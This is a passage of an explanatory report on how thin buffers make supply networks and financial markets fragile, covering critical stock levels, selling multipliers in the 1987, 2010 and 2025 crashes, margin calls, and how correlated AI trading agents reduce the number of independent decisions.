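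A *σ* of 0.78 is a severe shock, which takes a firm's productivity below 46% of its typical level in about one step in six. Few factories vary that much from week to week, and the model does not define the length of a step, so these simulations cannot give a safe number of days of stock. The way the boundary depends on stock, shocks and the number of inputs may still apply to real supply networks.

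Martin and colleagues derive that dependence for goods that spoil very fast in a network where each firm has many suppliers. Let *C* be the stock a firm has on hand, measured in steps of production. Between one step and the next, the worst of a firm's *K* suppliers typically sees its productivity multiplied by e<sup>−2*σ*√(ln *K*)</sup>. The stock on hand works in the opposite direction and multiplies what the firm can make by *C*. If the product of the two factors is above 1, the weakest firms catch up. If it is below 1, they fall further behind at each step until total output follows them down. The critical stock is therefore

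*C*<sub>c</sub> = e<sup>2*σ*√(ln *K*)</sup>.

With six inputs and a *σ* of 0.2, each firm needs about 1.7 steps' worth of stock. With a *σ* of 0.4 it needs 2.9, because doubling the shocks squares the requirement. A network that was safe in quiet years can therefore be well inside the fragile region after a modest rise in disruptions, even if no firm has changed how much stock it holds.

More stock does not always help, because firms have to use part of the network's output to replace what spoils. Beyond a certain shock size (a *σ* of about 1 in the main simulations), no level of stock prevents a collapse. For perishable goods, some of the slack has to come from something other than stock.

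### Rising volatility and hidden instability

If firms' shocks are independent, good and bad luck should largely cancel out. The total output of 750 separate firms of equal size would vary only about 1/27 as much, in percentage terms, as the output of one firm. Supply links weaken this cancellation. Martin and colleagues simulated 750 firms and measured the ratio of fluctuations in total output to fluctuations in total productivity. The ratio grew roughly as one over the square root of the distance to the critical shock size, so cutting the distance to a quarter doubled the ratio. With highly perishable goods, it grew as one over the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadrupled it. Near the critical size, each firm's output varies more, and firms run short together because they are waiting for the same missing inputs.

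An equation that Bouchaud uses in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* shows why slow recovery goes with large swings. Let *x* be the gap between output and its normal level, and suppose that *x* shrinks at a rate *k* while random shocks of size *s* keep disturbing it. The variance of *x* is *s*²/2*k*, and a disturbance takes a time of about 1/*k* to fade, so both double when *k* halves. If delivery records show that a network takes longer each year to recover from ordinary late deliveries, its buffers may be approaching the critical level, even if the late deliveries are no worse than before.

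The warning may come too late, though. For highly perishable goods, Martin and colleagues estimate that a collapse takes about *σ*<sub>c</sub>/(*σ* − *σ*<sub>c</sub>) steps, where *σ* is the shock size and *σ*<sub>c</sub> is its critical value. That is 10 steps when shocks are 10% above critical and 100 steps when they are 1% above. For most of those 100 steps, total output stays close to normal while the weakest firms fall behind.

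Tests with small shocks can also miss the risk of collapse. Martin and colleagues calculated that production recovers when every firm's output drops slightly and by the same amount. This holds throughout the range of stock levels they later simulated, even where larger shocks would destroy the network. A slightly smaller delivery doesn't affect a firm's output while the firm has spare stock of every input, but once the stock of one input runs out, every missing unit reduces output. A collapse therefore needs shocks large and uneven enough to empty some firms' stocks. Once output reaches zero, it stays there because no firm can make the inputs that others need to restart.

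A supply network could therefore pass a stress test that cuts all deliveries by the same small percentage, even if its stock is below the level at which it collapses. A better test stops individual suppliers completely, in many combinations, and tracks the shortages until they end or spread.

### How fast switching removes the fragile region

Now suppose each firm has *M* suppliers for each input instead of one, and can buy at every step from whichever is producing most. Each supplier has a roughly even chance of doing worse than in the previous step. If their luck is independent, the chance that all *M* suppliers of an input do worse at once is 1/2<sup>*M*</sup>, so a firm with *K* inputs can expect this to happen to *K*/2<sup>*M*</sup> of them. That number falls below 1 when *M* exceeds ln *K*/ln 2, and Martin and colleagues find that the fragile region then disappears. For a firm with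 ten inputs, the threshold is about 3.3, so it needs four suppliers for each input, its current one and three alternatives. With far fewer suppliers than the threshold, the fragile region remains but starts at shocks √*M* times as large as with one supplier.

This result depends on conditions that real firms often fail to meet. If four suppliers all buy the same chip from one plant, their failures are not independent, because a fire at that plant stops them all. Switching suppliers also has to be fast compared with the time a collapse takes, and a firm that needs months to approve a new part may be too late. The calculation tracks only how much each supplier produces and ignores the queue that forms when many customers turn to the same one. It would count Plant D as an adequate alternative for all ten pump manufacturers, even though the plant could supply only two of them.

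Elliott, Golub and Leduc's model of unreliable supply relationships, in which firms tend to spend too little on dependable supply, has a critical level too, though it concerns reliability instead of stock. Let *x* be the chance that a supply relationship works and *r* the share of firms able to produce. A given supplier can then deliver with probability *xr*. If a firm needs *m* inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each, then

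*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each, 97% of firms can produce when each supply relationship works 90% of the time, and 86% can when each works 85% of the time. At 84.4%, the share is 79%. Below that, it drops straight to zero. Each firm that stops producing leaves its customers with one fewer supplier, so some of them stop too, and in a long enough chain the losses never level off.

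The critical reliability falls from 84% to 65% when each input has three suppliers instead of two. With only one supplier per input, a very long chain collapses unless reliability is 100%. Purchasing agents that drop second suppliers can therefore cause a network to collapse even if the remaining suppliers are as reliable as before.

### Evidence from Covid-19, earthquakes and other disasters

The best test of whether stock protects firms comes from early 2020, when China closed factories one to two months before most other countries did. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) compares French firms that had been importing inputs from China with similar firms that had not. From February to June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell by 5.5% and their exports by 5% relative to the others. The team's earlier working paper (Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and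 Mejean, 2021) covers 33,483 firms that imported inputs and exported products, of which 14,880 had bought from China in the preceding five months. The gap was widest in April, at about 15% for exports and 12% for domestic sales, and had closed by June. These figures probably understate the damage, because firms in the comparison group also used parts with Chinese components.

Exposed firms with larger inventories before the lockdown had no statistically significant fall in exports. But this protection was temporary, and by 2021, after 18 months of the pandemic, stocks in French manufacturing were at a historic low.

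Having suppliers in several countries before the shock did not help. Exposed firms that had relied on China alone found new suppliers afterwards, and their imports followed much the same path as those of firms that were already diversified. Martin, Moran and colleagues wrongly cite this research as evidence that more diversified firms lost less. It does fit their argument that the ability to switch matters, because factories elsewhere were still open and could take new orders. Similarly, the ten pump manufacturers would not have needed a second supplier in advance if they had found three plants with spare capacity after the fire.

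The quarter of exposed firms that relied most on Chinese inputs fared no worse than the rest. This fits the model's assumption that a single missing part can stop production, since losing a small share of inputs can then do as much damage as losing a large one. The French evidence supports the model's assumptions, but it cannot show a critical stock level because it compares firms within one economy. Finding a threshold would require comparing whole networks with different amounts of stock.

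Martin, Moran and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that a shock to individual firms can spread along supply links and become a problem for the whole economy. Carvalho and colleagues studied the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and Barrot and Sauvagnat studied US firms whose suppliers suffered natural disasters. These disasters resemble the fire at plant A more than a pandemic does, because the initial damage was confined to certain places and the customers were often elsewhere.

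*The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains* simulates how a lockdown of Tokyo would affect individual firms, using parameter values that Inoue and Todo had fitted to the 2011 earthquake in Japan. In the model, firms aim to hold an average of nine days' supply of each input, and they cannot find new suppliers. The nine-day figure comes from fitting the model, so it may differ from what Japanese firms actually held.

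Inoue, Murase and Todo simulated the links among 1.6 million Japanese firms in *Do economic effects of the anti-COVID-19 lockdowns...* (2021). How much a lockdown cost a region depended largely on how far upstream its firms were, how easily customers could replace their suppliers, and how many loops its supply chains contained. In a loop, a firm indirectly supplies its own suppliers, so a shortage can return to where it began. Two industries with the same average stock may therefore have different critical levels.

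### Substitution, prices and the missing motive

Both the delay model and the model of perishable stock treat every input as essential, which exaggerates the danger wherever firms can use substitutes. A pump manufacturer that runs out of one grade of steel can often use another. Bouchaud compares the assumption that every input is essential with the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, which lets more of one input make up for less of another. An economy that follows this formula always has an equilibrium in which every firm survives, however the firms are connected. As inputs become harder to replace, some firms may have to fail before the rest can reach an equilibrium. Bouchaud adds that firms reduce their own ability to substitute when they cut the number of suppliers they use.

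Manufacturers can substitute more inputs when they have more time. A manufacturer can redesign a pump around a different controller in two years, but usually not in two weeks, which may be all the time its stock covers. The assumption that inputs are essential is therefore reasonable for specialised parts in a sudden outage, but poor for standard materials in a slow one.

A related objection is that the model of perishable stock leaves out prices. When controllers are scarce, their price should rise until the manufacturers that can most easily wait stop buying, which leaves more for those that would lose most without them. In the model, suppliers cut every order by the same percentage, so every customer runs short at once. Prices or a priority list might confine the damage to fewer firms.

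Martin, Moran and colleagues answer that prices cannot create missing stock in the short run. They cite a calculation by Geerolf about the loss of Russian gas in 2022. In one standard model of how prices balance supply and demand, gas prices would have had to rise 35-fold, but in practice much of the adjustment came from rationing and lower demand. Calvó López and Golub cite Germany's experience that year as an example of successful adaptation. The two accounts are compatible if firms and households adapted partly by using less. The French exporters did not raise their prices during the 2020 shortage, which also suggests that prices have little effect over a few months. They may have more effect in markets where buyers bid for each shipment.

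The weakest part of the argument is the claim that firms drive themselves to the boundary. Martin, Moran and colleagues choose the value of *κ* and hold it fixed. They argue that the cost of stock will push firms towards the critical level, but no firm in the model pays that cost or decides to cut its stock. The purchasing agents described earlier have reasons to cut, but they also have a reason to stop, because the usual formula for safety stock gives a higher figure when deliveries or demand become erratic, and both should become more erratic near the boundary. An agent that recalculates every day might therefore start rebuilding its stock before the network collapsed. It is doubtful that this would rescue the network if every agent did it in the same week. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues urge researchers to look for signs of such fragility in real production data.

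### What an assessor has to measure

These findings identify the numbers to collect for a particular network, but they don't give a safe level of stock for all networks. Analysts should count days of stock separately for each essential input. A pump manufacturer with 90 days of seals and 20 days of controllers stops production on day 20, even though its average is 55 days. Annual accounts don't show this because they give only the total value of inventories.

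Stock further up the chain also delays a shutdown. If the controller makers hold 15 days of chips, a fire at the chip plant stops the pump manufacturer after 35 days. If purchasing agents at both stages halve their stocks, the manufacturer stops after 17.5 days, and each firm would see only its own part of that cut.

The time needed to switch suppliers runs from the first missed delivery to the first usable part from another supplier, including tests, contracts and transport. If that takes 50 days and stock lasts 35, the pump manufacturer loses 15 days of production, but it would lose more than 32 after the agents cut its stock. The assessor should assume that competitors are looking for the same part at the same time. If only one other plant can make the part, the assessor also needs to know its spare capacity and who has first claim on it.

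Shared suppliers several steps upstream are the hardest to find. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues note that firms mostly plan around their direct suppliers and customers, and know much less about suppliers three or four links away. Official tables of trade between industries don't solve this problem. *Disruption of international trade and its propagation through firm-level domestic supply chains* warns that they leave out links between individual firms, and that these links can make a shock spread further. An assessor therefore has to ask each supplier where its own essential parts come from, and repeat the question up the chain until the same plants start to appear in the answers. Four controller makers that share a chip plant give no protection against its failure, and should count as one supplier when assessing that risk.

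With these figures, the assessor can simulate the network, first with today's stocks and suppliers and then with those the agents are likely to leave. Each run stops one or more plants and records how many firms run out of parts and how long they take to recover. The assessor can repeat the runs with steadily lower stocks to find the level at which losses begin to jump. If that level lies between today's stocks and those the agents are heading for, the planned stock cuts would take the network below its critical buffer level. If firms refuse to reveal their suppliers, the assessor can run the simulation with and without a suspected shared plant to see how much the result depends on that plant.

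## Trace how selling by one trading agent makes others sell

Shortages spread through a supply network because firms need one another's products, while losses in a market spread through prices. Two funds that have never traded with each other can force each other to sell if they hold the same bonds.

### From a small loss to a forced sale

Suppose a fund has £100 million of assets, financed by £10 million of its owners' capital and £90 million of debt. Its lender caps leverage at ten. If the assets lose £1 million in value, they fall to £99 million and the capital falls to £9 million, which raises leverage to eleven. Capital of £9 million supports only £90 million of assets, so the £1 million loss forces the fund's agent to sell £9 million of assets and repay debt with the money.

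Suppose the sale lowers the price by another 1%. The remaining £90 million of assets lose £0.9 million, the capital falls to £8.1 million, and the agent must sell £8.1 million more. Every other fund with the same assets has suffered both losses too, and any that were already at their limits are now selling.

In general, a fund that must keep its leverage at *L* sells *L* − 1 pounds of assets for every pound it loses. At a leverage of five, the same £1 million loss forces a sale of £4 million. A fund without debt doesn't have to sell unless another rule requires it. One such rule is a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell once the price reaches a stated level. Another is a margin call, a demand for more cash to cover losses on a contract. A trader without spare cash can meet a margin call only by selling something.

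A fund that borrows less than its lender allows has slack. If the limit were 12.5 and the fund's leverage were ten, it could lose about £2.2 million before it had to sell anything. A 1% fall in asset prices would force no sales, but a 3% fall would force large ones. Watching how such funds respond to ordinary daily price moves therefore reveals little about what they would do if prices fell sharply.

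### The selling multiplier

Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and each 1% fall triggers forced sales that lower the price by a further *k*%. The first round of forced sales takes off *k*%, the next takes off *k* times as much again, and so on. The total fall is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*),

as long as *k* is below 1. For any other initial fall, the total is that fall divided by 1 − *k*.

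| *k* | Initial fall | Next three rounds | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.9%, 0.81%, 0.729% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1%, 1%, 1% | No limit |

When *k* is 1, each round is as large as the one before, and the fall continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell, buyers arrive, or the exchange stops trading. The multiplier is very sensitive to *k* near 1. Raising *k* from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the total fall from 2% to 2.2%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the fall from 10% to 20%.

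Three quantities determine *k*. Let *s* be the share of the market that the agents hold, *r* the pounds they sell for each pound they lose, and *i* the percentage by which the price falls when someone sells 1% of the whole market. A 1% fall costs the agents *s*% of the market's value, they respond by selling *r* × *s*%, and the price falls by a further *i* × *r* × *s*%. So

*k* = *s* × *r* × *i*.

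If funds with a leverage of ten hold 5% of a bond market, and selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 1%, then *k* is 0.05 × 9 × 1, or 0.45. An initial 1% fall grows to 1.8%. If dealers then withdraw and price impact doubles, *k* rises to 0.9 and the same initial fall grows to 10%. Doubling the funds' share of the market instead would have the same effect. If the funds had a leverage of five, *k* would be only 0.4 even after the dealers withdrew.

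An assessor can estimate *s* from funds' reported holdings, and *r* from loan agreements and the agents' own instructions. Price impact is harder to estimate because most records of it come from days when few people were trying to sell. The ten bond funds in the opening example made the mistake of relying on such records.

Buyers can reduce the total fall. If each 1% fall attracts bargain hunters whose purchases raise the price by *h*%, the total fall becomes 1 / (1 − *k* + *h*) for each 1% of initial fall. With *k* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.4, a 1% initial fall grows to 2%, compared with 10% without the bargain hunters. Much of the disagreement about AI in markets is about whether it would raise *k* or *h* more.

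### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a popular way of limiting losses on shares in the 1980s. Computer models calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market, with fewer shares at lower prices (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). In one simple version, a pension fund with $100 million wants to keep at least $80 million, and holds four times its excess over that minimum in shares. It starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund has $92 million, the excess is $12 million, and the rule allows only $48 million in shares. The fund must sell $24 million of shares after losing $8 million, so *r* is 3, the same as for a fund with a leverage of four, although the pension fund has borrowed nothing.

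In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former staff member of the presidential inquiry into the crash recalls that funds worth $60–90 billion were following such rules. Most sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, because this was cheaper than selling the shares.

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a large US trade deficit and of a tax proposal that would make takeovers less attractive. By Friday evening the S&P 500 had lost more than 9% in a week, and the insurers had not managed to sell as much as their models prescribed. Other traders guessed this and tried to sell first. When the New York Stock Exchange opened on Monday 19 October, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by so much that shares making up 30% of the S&P 500 had still not begun trading half an hour later. The futures market in Chicago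 opened on time and fell at once. Traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets then sold shares in New York, which lowered share prices and triggered the insurers' models again.

The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% that day, according to the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). Three portfolio insurers alone sold nearly $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. From Tuesday's close to the following Monday's, shares lost 31% of their value although only 3% of them changed hands. If selling caused the whole fall, prices dropped by about 10% for each 1% of the market sold, but the bad news must account for part of the fall.

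The slack in this market was other traders' capacity to buy, and it ran out. The exchange's specialists, the market makers responsible for particular shares, bought heavily early on Monday, but their losses gradually left them unable to continue. The insurers had counted on that capacity more than anyone, because their method assumed they could sell as much as the model required at close to the current price. The Task Force called this assumption an "illusion of liquidity" and concluded that it had encouraged strategies that needed far more liquidity than the market could supply.

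Cash also ran short. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers of futures and guarantees their contracts, collected money from traders who had lost before it paid those who had gained. A trader whose gains and losses cancelled out still had to find cash for the losses first. By noon on Tuesday, two members of the Chicago clearing house had not received money they were owed, and rumours that the clearing house was insolvent kept some traders away. The Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply liquidity. Prices began a sustained recovery in the afternoon, once enough companies had announced they would buy back their own shares.

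It is still uncertain how much of the crash was due to portfolio insurance. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes a cascade of selling from portfolio insurers to futures to shares as perhaps the most widely held explanation. Carlson also gives weight to margin calls and to the lack of reliable information, as trades were taking more than an hour to appear. The concentration of selling supports the cascade explanation, since ten sellers accounted for half of Monday's futures volume excluding market makers, and many of them were portfolio insurers.

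### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The selling rule that mattered in 2010 responded to trading volume and ignored the price. The official account is in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a series of reports by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings and adds a study of every trade in the E-mini, a widely traded future on the S&P 500.

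In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) pointed out that traders were nervous that day about economic news from Europe, and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its selling algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

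On an ordinary day, high volume means there are many buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If that raises volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, an agent that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 3,600 contracts in the next minute instead of 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter orders during the pause, so new buy orders could meet the stop-loss orders waiting to sell, as the futures industry's trade body FIA explained. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept selling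 until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but the market could now absorb the sales.

The disruption had meanwhile moved to individual shares and exchange-traded funds. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2.40 level. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which had turned into orders to sell at any price. By 3.08 most prices were back to normal.

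In the official account, high-frequency traders first bought some of what the fund was selling and later sold aggressively themselves. These firms buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the business found this account convincing. The fund's own conduct is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a claim by the data firm Nanex that the fund's algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers. They also mention a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

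Kirilenko and colleagues used trade records to identify high-frequency traders, the 16 most active accounts that normally ended each day with almost no position. As a group, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped sharply. The relationship between their trades and price changes was still much the same as on the three previous days, whereas that of the slower market makers had changed. The high-frequency traders had kept to their usual strategy rather than panicking, but that strategy did not allow them to hold anything close to the 75,000 contracts being sold.

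These accounts had made up a third of trading volume on the preceding days, which made the market look deep. The fund's algorithm treated that volume as capacity to hold contracts. Other traders bought most of the excess, probably because they could offset their purchases by selling shares at the same moment, which moved the selling pressure from futures to shares. The investors with stop-loss orders had also relied on buyers who weren't there, since such an order limits a loss only if someone is ready to buy near the chosen price.

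### Crypto liquidations, 10 October 2025

By 2025 the whole sequence could run without anyone placing an order. Much cryptocurrency trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader might deposit $1,000 and take a position worth $10,000. As Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, a price fall of about 10% then wipes out the deposit, so the exchange's software tries to close the position before the losses exceed the deposit, which is called liquidation. If the order book doesn't have enough buy orders for the sale, a backstop fund may take over the position. As a last resort, the exchange closes the profitable positions of traders on the other side, which is called auto-deleveraging.

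On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced new tariffs on Chinese imports. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest total on record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging (*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, 2026). On Hyperliquid, it closed about $2.05 billion of positions, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places the episode within a five-minute window.

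*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) measures *k* during a crash instead of assuming it, using data from Hyperliquid, which publishes every trade and marks the forced ones. The day before the crash, *k* was about 0.03. It rose to about 0.2 in the first half-hour, which gives a multiplier of only 1.25, and then fell to 0.14. About 88% of the forced selling came in the first 30 minutes, which looks more like one large wave of selling than a long chain reaction. The backstop also interrupted the chain. In the worst minute, it took $576 million of the $641 million the exchange had to dispose of, so only $64 million reached the order book and moved the price.

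A second estimate divides the $733 million in forced sales over the whole crash by the $644 million in the first half-hour, giving a multiplier of 1.14. This evidence is weaker because software can complete many rounds of liquidation in half an hour, and the calculation treats all of them as part of the initial shock.

Garcia Seuma also acknowledges that *k* for the market as a whole could have been much higher, because prices on different exchanges move together and a forced sale on one can trigger liquidations on another. Suppose there are two exchanges, and a 1% fall on either causes a further fall of 0.2% there and 0.7% on the other. Someone who measured only the first exchange's own feedback would expect a 1% shock there to become 1.25%. With the feedback between exchanges included, the total fall is 5.3% on the first and 4.7% on the second. Nobody has measured the real cross-exchange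 effect in October 2025. Binance no longer publishes its individual liquidations, according to Garcia Seuma's earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

Garcia Seuma tested whether *k* could have warned an assessor of seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025, and found that it could not. Estimates of *k* before a crash were not reliably higher than before similar price declines that did not become crashes, and a higher *k* was not followed by larger amplification. Simulations suggested that the tests of amplification had at least a 95% chance of detecting the effect the formula predicts. One reason *k* did not predict crashes is that its two components tended to offset each other, with fewer positions close to liquidation when price impact was high. The multiplier explains how a fall grows and helps to compare one set of rules with another, but these results do not support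 using it to warn of a crash.

Traders with tenfold leverage had almost no slack to absorb a bad day. The order books also lost slack, thinning as the fall began, and the cost of a sizeable trade on Hyperliquid rose three- to nine-fold. The exchanges had relied on those order books, because a liquidation protects an exchange only if someone buys. Some cautious traders, who owned coins and had bet on a price fall to protect against losses, had relied on the exchanges to keep that bet open. They could lose their protection halfway through the crash, when auto-deleveraging closed the winning bet.

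### When margin calls reach power stations and nickel producers

Forced trades can also drain cash from firms that make things. Suppose a power company sells futures in spring to fix the price of a million megawatt-hours of next winter's electricity at €100 each. In summer the price rises to €400. The futures have lost €300 million, and the clearing house requires that amount in cash by the next day. The company will recover the money by selling its electricity at the higher price, but only when winter comes, so it may run out of cash before then even though it is solvent.

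This happened across Europe in 2022, as Russia cut its gas deliveries. The German gas importer Uniper had arranged up to €10 billion of loans and guarantees by January, €8 billion of it from its parent company, the Finnish utility Fortum. At the end of August Fortum reported that its own collateral had grown by €1 billion in a week, to about €5 billion, and in September the Finnish state agreed to lend it up to €2.35 billion. On 8 March of the same year, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange passed $100,000 a tonne, about twice the previous day's close. The Chinese producer Tsingshan and others had large positions that lost money as the price rose. The exchange's clearing house calculated that it would have to call for nearly $20 billion in margin. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled that morning's trades.

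In this case, the feedback pushes prices up. A company that cannot pay its margin calls has to buy futures to close its short position, which raises the price and increases the margin calls of every other producer in the same position. The slack these firms lacked was cash and unused credit. They had counted on their futures to make them safer, but the futures protected them only against falling prices.

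The same cash often backs up the supply chain as well. If the power company has €200 million in reserve, its treasury agent may count that money as cover for margin calls, while its purchasing agent counts it as cover for an emergency fuel order and so keeps less fuel in stock. Each calculation looks sound on its own. In the example, the summer margin call takes all €200 million and leaves the company €100 million short, just when fuel is scarce and suppliers want payment in advance. An assessor should therefore list everything a firm is relying on its cash to cover, and check whether one event could make several of those payments due at once.

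### What AI changes

The rules behind the three crashes were fixed instructions that needed nothing like a modern AI model. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI will make such crises faster and more severe. In their account, AI aggravates three existing weaknesses (leverage, shortages of liquidity, and the difficulty of seeing what others are doing) rather than introducing a new one.

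The argument starts from each institution's choice in a crisis between staying in the market and selling. The more the others sell, the more an institution loses by staying. Suppose a fund would lose £4 million by staying if the others sell, and would give up £1 million by selling if they don't. It should sell if the chance that the others will sell is above 20%, because 0.2 × £4 million equals 0.8 × £1 million. Human managers looking at different information reach that threshold at different times, and some never do. Agents with the same data and similar models may all reach it in the same second. If each agent also has information on how alike they are, it can treat its own decision to sell as good evidence that the others are selling.

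Bouchaud illustrates the same kind of interaction with a restaurant whose customers like company. If they care enough about company, the restaurant can be full or nearly empty at the same price, depending on its history. A market in which funds prefer to do what other funds are doing can also have two such states, and can switch between them with little change in the value of the assets traded.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add that agents may respond directly to one another's actions. In their model, the more weight agents give to what their peers do, the more any harm is multiplied. If that weight increases under stress, the agents begin to fail together even without a shared shock. Nagaraj and Lee emphasize that their numbers are only illustrative, so the model does not show how large the effect would be in a real market.

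Speed does not appear in the formula for *k*, so a faster sell-off is not automatically a deeper one, but it does give buyers less time to respond. With *k* at 0.9, just over half of the total fall happens in the first seven rounds, counting the initial fall as the first. Buyers have a week to raise money and decide whether to buy if each round takes a day, but only seven seconds if each takes a second. In 1987, companies had not announced enough share purchases to turn the market until Tuesday afternoon, which would be far too late in a crash that fast.

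The counter-argument is that well-informed agents should buy when prices fall too far. An agent that can tell forced sales from sales based on bad news can pick up bargains, and its purchases raise *h*. The economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, argued that in 1987 other investors could not tell that the insurers were selling because of a rule rather than new information about companies. He thought buyers might have come sooner if the insurers had announced their sales in advance. An AI agent might recognise such a pattern without an announcement. The rapid recovery in 2010 also shows that buyers can return within minutes when a price is plainly wrong.

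Danielsson and Uthemann accept much of this. In their analysis, AI can absorb small shocks, and staying in the market or even buying can be an agent's best choice. The disagreement is about large shocks, when an agent that buys too early may go bankrupt before the price recovers. The two views are compatible if AI makes small falls rarer and large ones worse. That would make the risk harder to judge, because long calm periods also raise volatility-based limits and let funds borrow more.

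To buy a bargain it has recognised, an agent also needs cash, or room to borrow, that the same fall has not already used up. In August 2007, quantitative funds that held similar shares lost money together, and a fund with such losses is in no state to buy from the others. If agents have cut funds' cash from 8% of assets to 2%, they may recognise every bargain but be able to afford few. With *k* at 0.9, a drop in *h* from 0.4 to 0.1 turns a 2% fall into a 5% one, even if every agent values the assets correctly.

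## Measure how many independent decisions the agents are making

A market absorbs one fund's sales more easily if other funds are buying. The purchases and sales of a thousand agents largely cancel out if the agents decide independently, but much less so if they tend to decide alike. In that case, the thousand may move prices as much as two independent traders, each five hundred times as large as one agent. An assessor therefore needs to know the number of independent decisions the agents are making, which can be far below the number of agents.

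### From correlation to an effective number

Suppose *N* agents each place one order a day, with sales counted as negative. Each agent's orders have a variance of *σ*² (the square of the standard deviation), and the orders of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. A correlation of 1 means that the two always move together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The variance of the total order is *Nσ*², plus *ρσ*² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ways to match one agent with another. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average order:

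*σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

The average order of *M* uncorrelated agents has a variance of *σ*²/*M*. The two variances are equal when

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

This *M* is the effective number of independent decision-makers, meaning the number of uncorrelated agents whose average would vary as much as the real population's average. If some pairs of agents are more correlated than others, *ρ* is the average correlation across all pairs.

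| Average correlation | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.48 a thousand agents are barely more diverse than ten. If each agent's daily order has a standard deviation of £1 million, the total order of a thousand independent agents has a standard deviation of about £32 million. At a correlation of 0.48 it is £693 million, so market makers need about 22 times as much capacity to handle a typical day.

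The effective number describes typical variation and can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose each of a thousand agents sells on 1% of trading days. On one day in a thousand, a shared cause makes all of them sell, and their other sales are independent. The correlation between any two agents' sales is about 0.1, so the effective number is about ten. The thousand agents all sell on the same day about once every four years, whereas the probability that ten independent agents would all sell on a given day is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

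Correlation can also rise under stress, for example when a price fall pushes many funds over their leverage limits at once. An assessor should therefore measure it in scenarios with sharp price falls as well as on ordinary days.

### How alike LLM traders are

The correlation of 0.48 comes from an experiment on LLMs. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) divided each model's trading into corrective and non-corrective parts. If an asset worth $120 trades at $100, purchases that respond to the $20 gap are corrective because they push the price towards the asset's true value. All other trading is non-corrective, including responses to a recent price trend, a portfolio limit or a news story. Non-corrective trades can be sensible, but if many agents make the same ones, they don't cancel out.

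The team gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then fitted a line relating each model's trades to the gap and subtracted it. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated the correlation between the remainders.

Pairs of more capable models were more alike. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across subjects, and with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes. Neither tests trading. Capability and shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 47.5% with the ratings. Capability was a significant predictor in both cases, but shared provider was not. This does not settle whether a mix of providers would reduce selling across a market, which also depends on how the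 agents interact.

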